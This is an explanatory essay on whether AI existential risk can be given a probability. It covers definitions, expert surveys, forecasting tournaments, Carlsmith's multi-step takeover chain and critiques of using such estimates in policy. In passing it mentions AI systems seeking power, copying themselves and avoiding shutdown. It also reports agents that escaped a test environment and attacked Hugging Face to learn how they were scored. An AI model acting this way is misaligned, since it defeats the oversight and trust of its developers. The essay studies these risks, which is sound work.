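# Is existential risk from AI a probability question? Reasoning about unlikely catastrophes

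## What does it mean to give an AI catastrophe a probability?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off than it could have been. Researchers, company heads and forecasters who discuss this risk often give it a probability, such as 10%, 1% or one in a million. This number, informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's degree of belief that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People compare these numbers, average them in surveys and cite them in arguments over how fast AI should advance.

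A probability of AI catastrophe is harder to interpret than a chance of rain. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can draw on thousands of earlier forecasts, but there are no earlier AI catastrophes to count. Two people who both say "10%" may also have different disasters in mind.

### Which catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss could come from a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a world dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds a case in which people remain numerous and even prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over civilisation's direction. It calls for a separate argument for each of these outcomes. Evidence that AI could wreck the world economy is not yet evidence that it could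 kill everyone, because people are scattered across the planet and some depend very little on modern infrastructure.

These outcomes differ from other disasters because they are permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when recovery is impossible. Its historical examples of catastrophe are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. By this definition, a war that killed billions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

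Existential catastrophe is hard to define exactly. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), and they pick out different events. Greaves points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe. From an impartial point of view, the end of *Homo sapiens* is not always a catastrophe either, if beings with comparable intelligence and capacity for well-being take our place. Many writers therefore prefer a broader definition, such as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

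Whether an event destroys humanity's potential depends on what "potential" means. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and has about a 1% chance of being overthrown; otherwise it lasts until humanity dies out. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the takeover has not destroyed it, since the good future remains open. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact causes humanity to lose most of its future, the takeover has about a 99% probability of being one, and nobody can be sure until much later. Greaves herself would judge the event by the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. On that definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe from the day it happens, because nearly all the probability has moved to bad futures. People who agree on every fact about this regime, including the 1%, could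 therefore still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

In another of Greaves's cases, advanced AI makes a dictatorship permanent, but only the dictatorship's inner circle knows this. Everyone else still reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. Greaves counts the takeover as the catastrophe and its later discovery only as evidence that the catastrophe happened. That seems right, and it means that an existential catastrophe could happen and the survivors might be unable to tell whose forecast was correct.

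### Frequency and credence

A frequency is how often an event of a given kind happens in a long record of similar cases, such as the share of heads in a thousand coin tosses. If 50 of every 1,000 drivers insured with a company have an accident in a year, the frequency is 5%, and the company can use it to set premiums. Estimating the risk for a single driver is more complicated because she belongs to several groups at once (people of her age, people in her city, people who drive at night), each with its own accident rate. Statisticians call the chosen group the reference class. Choosing it takes judgement, even though the rate within it can be found by counting.

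People sometimes give probabilities to events that have no past record. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war "somewhere between one out of three and even", though he had no set of similar crises from which to calculate a frequency. The natural way to read his figure is as a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 1. People have credences about everyday matters too. Pettigrew's *The Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of being 20% confident that one switched off the gas before going out.

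A credence should be more than a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* observes that in a criminal investigation there may be a fact about how strongly the evidence supports each suspect's guilt, whatever any detective feels. Philosophers call this the evidential probability, and it gives credences a standard to meet. Greaves also considers reading Kennedy's figure as an objective chance, a feature of the political situation itself, much as a fair coin has an even chance of heads whether or not physics is fundamentally deterministic. She leans towards evidential probabilities because it is unclear which theory of human affairs would supply objective chances.

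As with the missile crisis, the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are credences, perhaps informed by frequencies of other things. If a hundred researchers answer a survey and their mean is 10%, that figure is still an average of credences and doesn't come from observing how often such catastrophes happen.

The standard argument that degrees of belief should obey the mathematics of probability goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and is based on betting. In Hájek's illustration, someone whose degree of belief, or credence, in heads is ½ values a bet that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) describes a person who will pay $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains today and $0.60 for one that returns $1 if it does not. Together the bets cost $1.10 and return exactly $1, so she loses ten cents whatever the weather. Philosophers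 call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Her credences of 0.5 and 0.6 break the rules of probability because they should add up to 1, and any credences that break those rules leave a person open to a Dutch book.

She could decline to bet, and a careless bookmaker who took the wrong side of both bets would give her a sure profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* therefore concludes that the problem with incoherent credences cannot be that they will lead to actual losses. Ramsey's view that incoherence is a kind of inconsistency is more persuasive, because the two prices in the rain example amount to conflicting opinions about the chance of rain.

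Coherence is a weak requirement. Someone who is 99.9% sure that AI will kill everyone by Friday and 0.1% sure that it won't is coherent, and so is someone with the two numbers reversed. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either of them, even though one of them is almost certain of something false. The betting argument can reveal contradictions among a person's credences, but it doesn't show whether those credences fit the evidence.

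The rules of probability have some use here. Pettigrew notes that nobody should be more confident of a two-metre rise in sea level over the next century than of a one-metre rise, since the larger rise includes the smaller. By the same rule, a person's credence in human extinction from AI by 2100 cannot exceed their credence in an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

### An event, a date and a condition

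The argument for using numbers is that words can hide disagreement. The explanatory page *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another. A number on its own is also ambiguous, because people count different outcomes as doom. According to the same page, some include dystopias while others count only extinction, and some count only disasters before a date such as 2040. People also disagree about the more technical term "existential risk". In the discussion of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant holds that the term has a well-defined meaning, which includes a moderate but permanent loss of human power. Another has the impression that most people use it for something more substantial.

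The date attached to a probability matters more than it may seem. A 10% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.14% a year. A 10% chance within five years is about 2% a year, about fifteen times as high, and would call for much greater urgency.

Then there is the condition. Many estimates start with an "if": if somebody builds AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything, how likely is a catastrophe? An estimate of this kind is conditional, and to get from it to an unconditional one we need the probability of the "if". Let A be the arrival of superhuman AI by 2100 and C an existential catastrophe caused by AI by the same date. Then

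P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A).

Suppose, for illustration, that a person thinks superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and that a catastrophe is 20% likely if it does. The probability of both is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10%. If someone asks for her p(doom), she might honestly answer "20%" if she takes the question to assume that superhuman AI arrives, or "10%" if she doesn't.

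Her total is also slightly above 10%, because she still has to add the second product. AI that never reaches superhuman level might also do permanent damage. If she gives that a 2% chance, it adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, making her total 11%. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about a different split. They separate permanent outcomes that follow an acute, civilisation-wide catastrophe from those that arrive without one, for instance through a gradual handover of decisions to machines. They warn that an estimate can leave out the latter only if it explicitly assumes that their probability is zero.

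People can also give the same total for different reasons. If we leave weaker AI aside, the woman in the example gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, and so does a colleague who is certain that superhuman AI will arrive by 2100 and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% when it does. If it arrives and they learn nothing else, her estimate rises to 20% while his stays at 10%. This is a good reason to ask for the parts as well as the total, and some people who work on the problem already think in parts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that the term combines AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all value, and prefers to estimate the risk given particular circumstances, such as whether AI systems are scheming against their developers or whether a responsible company has a three-year lead.

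### What people do about it

The danger from AI depends from the start on what people decide to build and how carefully they build it, unlike an asteroid's path, which people can affect only by launching a mission to deflect it. *What is "p(doom)"?* reports the physicist Michael Nielsen's objection that people in the AI industry use the concept fatalistically, as though the probability were fixed whatever they did.

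His complaint is fair when people confuse a forecast of what will happen with an estimate of what would happen if nobody acted. Suppose the risk is 4% with strong safeguards and 20% without them, and there is a 75% chance that governments and companies adopt them. The forecast is then 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. If they took the 8% as a reason to drop the safeguards, the risk would be 20%. The decision about whether the safeguards are worth having should depend on how much they reduce the risk, which is 16 percentage points and can't be read off the 8% forecast.

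People can misread changes in an estimate in a similar way. Revisiting the dangers he described in *The Precipice*, Ord gives two reasons why the risk from climate change now looks smaller. People lowered the risk by acting to bring emissions below what business as usual would have produced. Scientists also found evidence that temperatures will respond less strongly to emissions than they had feared, which would mean the risk had been lower all along. A p(doom) estimate could fall for either reason, so a fall doesn't by itself show that precautions worked.

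More subtly, "if nobody acts" can refer either to what inaction would be evidence for or to what it would bring about. A person choosing a policy needs to know what it would bring about. Suppose governments would neglect safeguards mainly in a world where AI had already proved harmless. Learning that they had neglected them would then be good news about AI, and the probability of catastrophe given neglect would be low. But abandoning safeguards now, when we don't know whether AI is harmless, might still be very dangerous. Greaves relies on the same distinction when she denies that discovering a permanent dictatorship is itself a catastrophe.

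### From probability to risk

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value. Greaves's weighted average of possible futures is an expected value. For losses, engineers and insurers often define risk similarly, as probability times severity. A house with a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost $200,000 has a flood risk of $2,000 a year. A 20% chance each year of a $10,000 burglary is also a risk of $2,000 a year. The two risks are equal on this definition, but many households would worry more about the flood, because they could afford the burglary and the flood would ruin them.

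In everyday speech, "risk" often means the probability alone. Someone who says the risk from AI is 10% has given only one of the two factors. The other, how bad the catastrophe would be, is also disputed. Greaves notes that premature extinction is enormously bad if one adds up the well-being of everyone who would ever have lived, but that it is less clear what follows from views that care about how things go for particular people and give no weight to bringing more people into existence.

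A disagreement about "10%" may therefore be about any of three questions. The first is whether anyone can state a probability for an AI catastrophe at all. Logically, they can, if the probability is a credence and comes with an event, a date and a condition. The second is whether we can trust the number, which depends on the evidence and the judgement of whoever produced it. Coherence doesn't make it trustworthy. The third is whether the number settles what to do. That also depends on how bad the outcome would be, how much our actions would change its probability, and whether multiplying these two factors is a sound guide for losses this large. A sceptic can therefore accept that a 10% credence is meaningful, distrust it completely, and still favour precautions.

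## What estimates have been made, and how?

Most estimates of the risk from AI come from asking people for a probability. Some researchers have surveyed thousands of AI scientists, others have had forecasters debate for months, and a few have broken the catastrophe into steps and estimated the probability of each. The estimates range from about 0.1% to well over 50%.

### Surveys

The longest-running series of surveys began in 2016 with 352 respondents. AI Impacts published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The research organisation, based in Berkeley, California, polls people who publish at the leading AI conferences.

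In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers responded, and 1,321 of them answered a version of the question that asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median (the middle answer) was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers can pull the mean well above the median. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

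Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines at the time turned this into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered, and it specified no date. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

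AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth round in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion. People favour round numbers, so a modest shift can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The researchers still disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the lower quartile at 1% and the upper quartile at 25%.

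Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and nobody knows what the rest would have said. After the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate, a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who see little danger may not have opened the survey, which would raise the risk estimates. The effect of other gaps in the sample is less clear. Portfolio notes that it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

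The fourth round also gives a reason to doubt that researchers have settled views about advanced AI. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Someone who expects machines to beat people at every task should presumably expect them to be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain.

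### Whom one asks

The choice of respondents can affect the estimate more than the question's wording does. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They have probably thought about the question more than most AI researchers, but many chose this work because the risk already worried them.

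Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. They used the AI Impacts question, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and offered seven ranges as answers. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. People who attend a talk about that book are not a representative sample of the public, and the added assumption may also have raised their answers.

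An hour later, the median had moved to the 60–80% range, but 61% of the audience gave the same answer as before and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, so the change in the median overstates how persuasive the talk was. People who knew a little about the subject moved most. Nine of those 15 gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their answers, and none raised them.

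Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human researchers gave. Counting these as 241 more expert opinions would be a mistake, because the models have probably learned from text that includes the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

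Individual researchers also state figures in public, often for different time periods or under different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction at more than 10% within a decade, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams might still consider extinction less likely overall than Irving does if he thinks a slowdown is likely.

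Other people decline to give a number, so a median or mean of the estimates leaves them out. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and some said too little is known to make an estimate.

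Some estimates for smaller disasters are much higher. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The threshold for "catastrophic" was harm such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures provide very little evidence about the risk of extinction.

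### A tournament

A questionnaire gives people little reason to think hard or listen to anyone who disagrees. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to encourage both. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The 169 participants estimated the chance of various disasters, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with money for those who succeeded.

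The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, about an eighth as much. People who quote the tournament sometimes leave out one of the groups. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate only as "near 3 per cent".

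Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Several of them later blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details, and another doubted that a comment thread could handle such complicated subjects. Participants also dropped out, at rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, according to one commenter on the institute's announcement.

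Besides expertise, the two groups differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from people's general sense of how dangerous the world is, as well as from their views about AI.

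When the institute asked members of the public to estimate extinction risk as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower than when it asked for percentages. A drop that large would turn 5% into one in 20 million. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament itself, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as a critic replied, an effect that large could shrink a great deal among experts and still change their figures drastically.

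### Does a good record help?

One might try to choose between the two groups by comparing their accuracy on other questions. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers.

Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting, for example, that green hydrogen would be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting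 in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change, although taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-range risks. So neither sceptics nor people who fear a catastrophe can cite this record as evidence that the best forecasters agree with them. But the result doesn't show that all the long-range estimates are equally good. The groups' accuracy scores were close together, which would make a correlation hard to detect, and skill at predicting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judging whether AI could escape human control.

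A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress has not necessarily underestimated its danger. She might be surprised by the Olympiad result and still think that very capable AI will be easy to control. But many forecasters expect faster progress to bring more danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, covers the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. If someone accepts both figures, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and raises her credence in rapid progress from 20% to 50%, her estimate of the risk should rise from 3.6% to 6%.

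The superforecasters' low extinction figures are hard to attribute to a general belief that AI is harmless. In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group came through recommendations from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and neither group was a random sample.

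Over eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. In that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

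The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 1.2 points.

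Sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory, and some evidence of that kind has since appeared. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to work out how the test was scoring them. About 700 agents took part. A sceptic could reasonably be more concerned after this, though gaming a test falls far short of disempowering humanity.

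The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the worried group 88%, that AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work would exist by 2100. They gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the gap between 0.12% and 20% is therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong and which bad outcomes count.

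In making these forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived on their continents. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. One reader of the study suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer such an argument, since there is no precedent to cite. Another thought this was probably the explanation, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

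### Multiplying out a chain

An argument with several steps can be turned into a probability by estimating each step and multiplying. The standard example is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In his account, AI causes a catastrophe before 2070 if six things happen:

1. It becomes possible to build sufficiently advanced AI systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
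3. Aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways.
5. They gain enough power to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gave about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to about 10%.

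Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* adapts this chain. It assumes that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), drops the 2070 deadline, and adds a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task. Bates, who has a background in health economics, asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. Their average answers multiply out as follows.

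| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Average answer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 44.2% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 37.6% |
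| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 21.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 18.7% |

A chain like this lets people see exactly where they disagree. If someone accepts every other line but halves the fifth, the probability that AGI gains that much power, their total also halves, to about 9.4%.

Bates's main argument is that multiplying averages hides how uncertain people are about each step. A smaller example shows why. Suppose that a catastrophe needs three steps, and that the probability of each is either 10% or 90%, with an even chance of either. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. But there are eight equally likely combinations:

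- One has three high values and gives a risk of 72.9%.
- Three have two high values and give 8.1%.
- Three have one high value and give 0.9%.
- One has no high values and gives 0.1%.

The mean of the eight is still 12.5%, but half of them are below 1%. One low probability makes the product small, and a high one elsewhere can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

Bates applied this idea to the survey by running 5,000 simulations. Each simulation drew one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave 50% or more. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, which is the 5,000th root of their product. Very small values pull this mean down sharply. In the three-step example, it is 2.7%.

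Neither of these geometric means is the credence a person should have in a catastrophe. If she thinks the eight combinations in the example are equally likely, her credence should be the ordinary mean, 12.5%. The one-in-eight chance of a 72.9% risk contributes about nine percentage points, however small the risk is in the other combinations. Bates acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the spread. The spread is useful because it shows how much we could learn. Finding out whether people could contain a misaligned AGI, for instance, might raise or lower our estimate a great deal.

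The simulations also pick each answer independently, so they can combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's confidence about containment. In reality, the probabilities of the steps may be correlated. If the three values in the example were always all high or all low, the risk would be 72.9% half the time and 0.1% the other half, and the mean would be 36.5% instead of 12.5%. Bates's respondents may have had such correlations in mind. When asked directly for the probability of an out-of-control AGI catastrophe, they gave an average of 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7% from multiplying the steps.

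A chain can also understate the total risk because it covers only one route to disaster. In Bates's version, the third line removes every case in which someone deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. On the survey's averages, these make up 0.972 × 0.728 × 0.375, or about 26.5%, of all cases. If a fifth of them ended in an existential catastrophe, they would add 5.3 percentage points and bring the total to about 24%. The chain might also leave out a gradual handover of decisions to machines, with no single attempt to seize power.

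The worried participants in the adversarial collaboration summarised their view as being that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival needed six things to go right, each with a 90% chance given that the earlier ones had, the chance of all six going right would be about 53%, and the risk would be 47%. Risk estimates therefore tend to be low when people split the disaster into steps and high when they split survival into steps, unless they check that every step is necessary and that each probability takes the earlier steps into account.

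## Are the estimates too unreliable to guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on any of these figures, because nobody can show a government why it should believe one estimate rather than another a hundred times smaller. The two Princeton computer scientists accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events, and they don't object to researchers or companies forecasting AI risk for their own purposes.

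Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. People seem less inclined to ask when the subject is AI, perhaps because most percentages they see come from a sound method. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by deducing the probability from a theory of how the thing works, or by asking people to trust her judgement.

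### What a government owes its citizens

A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, whereas someone who publishes odds on a horse race does not, because anyone can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor take it as a principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly for anyone to use. The people and companies who would lose by it could fairly ask for a reason, and "the experts' median was 3%" is a poor one unless somebody can explain where the 3% came from.

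This principle puts the whole burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say so openly, and they set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions. Someone who believes AI companies are exposing her to a danger she never agreed to might reply that the companies owe her a justification too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. People can sometimes tell that a measure raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. For example, removing a smoke alarm makes a house more dangerous whatever the chance of a fire. But the effect of restricting AI is far less obvious, and they leave their argument for a later essay.

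### Looking for similar cases

An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by about 20% depending on the reference class, which is still accurate enough to set premiums. Political events are harder to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the eurozone. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and look up how often those happen.

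They think extinction from AI is much further from anything in the record. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. In their view, we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws a similar contrast between estimates of AI risk and the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662, Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone with the same records could check his sums.

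In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff had already tried to apply Tetlock's method for Greece to AI. He collected categories of past cases that superhuman AI might belong to and worked out what each would imply about the chance of human extinction within 50 years.

| Past cases | Lowest and highest estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Other species after a newly capable species appeared | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
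| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | almost 0% to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI incidents so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0% to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, supernovas and other known threats | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The estimates vary widely even within a row. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans arrived. If AI resembles the arrival of humans, that suggests a 50% chance of extinction. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average for a great ape is 50% ÷ 8, or 6.25%. Averaged over some 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. All three figures are based on the same extinctions, and the fossil record doesn't show whether superhuman AI should be compared to humans, great apes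 or primates in general.

The figures for inventions have a different weakness. They depend on how many past inventions one thinks looked threatening, and on the choice of formula. No invention has killed everyone so far, so the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula to estimate the chance for the next invention as 0.5 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of harmless inventions so far. Seven harmless inventions give 6.25% and 81 give 0.6%.

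Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the reference classes. He discusses the objection that this is "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the past cases that suit it. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low figure. For example, the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried she should be.

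That is useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor's dismissal of these comparisons seems too sweeping in light of it. But the top of his range is nearly 1,700 times the bottom, so a government can't use the comparisons to choose an estimate.

Plentiful data might not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses the example of terrorism. Researchers have compiled the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. The tolls follow a clear statistical pattern, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover death tolls across about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. A very slight downward curve in the pattern could make the probability a thousand times smaller, and future weapons could make it far larger.

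People who defend forecasting for policy answer that governments have to deal with unprecedented events anyway, and that forecasters have sometimes predicted such events well. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This suggests that forecasting doesn't need a long list of identical cases. But those forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border and draw on a long history of invasions, so their success is weak evidence that people can forecast extinction.

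### Deducing the risk from a theory

In a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor retell, Holmes announces before a stakeout that the chance of catching his suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be exact because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and he can predict the rest of the man's behaviour. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact in a similar way because asteroids obey known physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but even if they are right, their estimates can't be used to predict whether people would lose control of such an AI.

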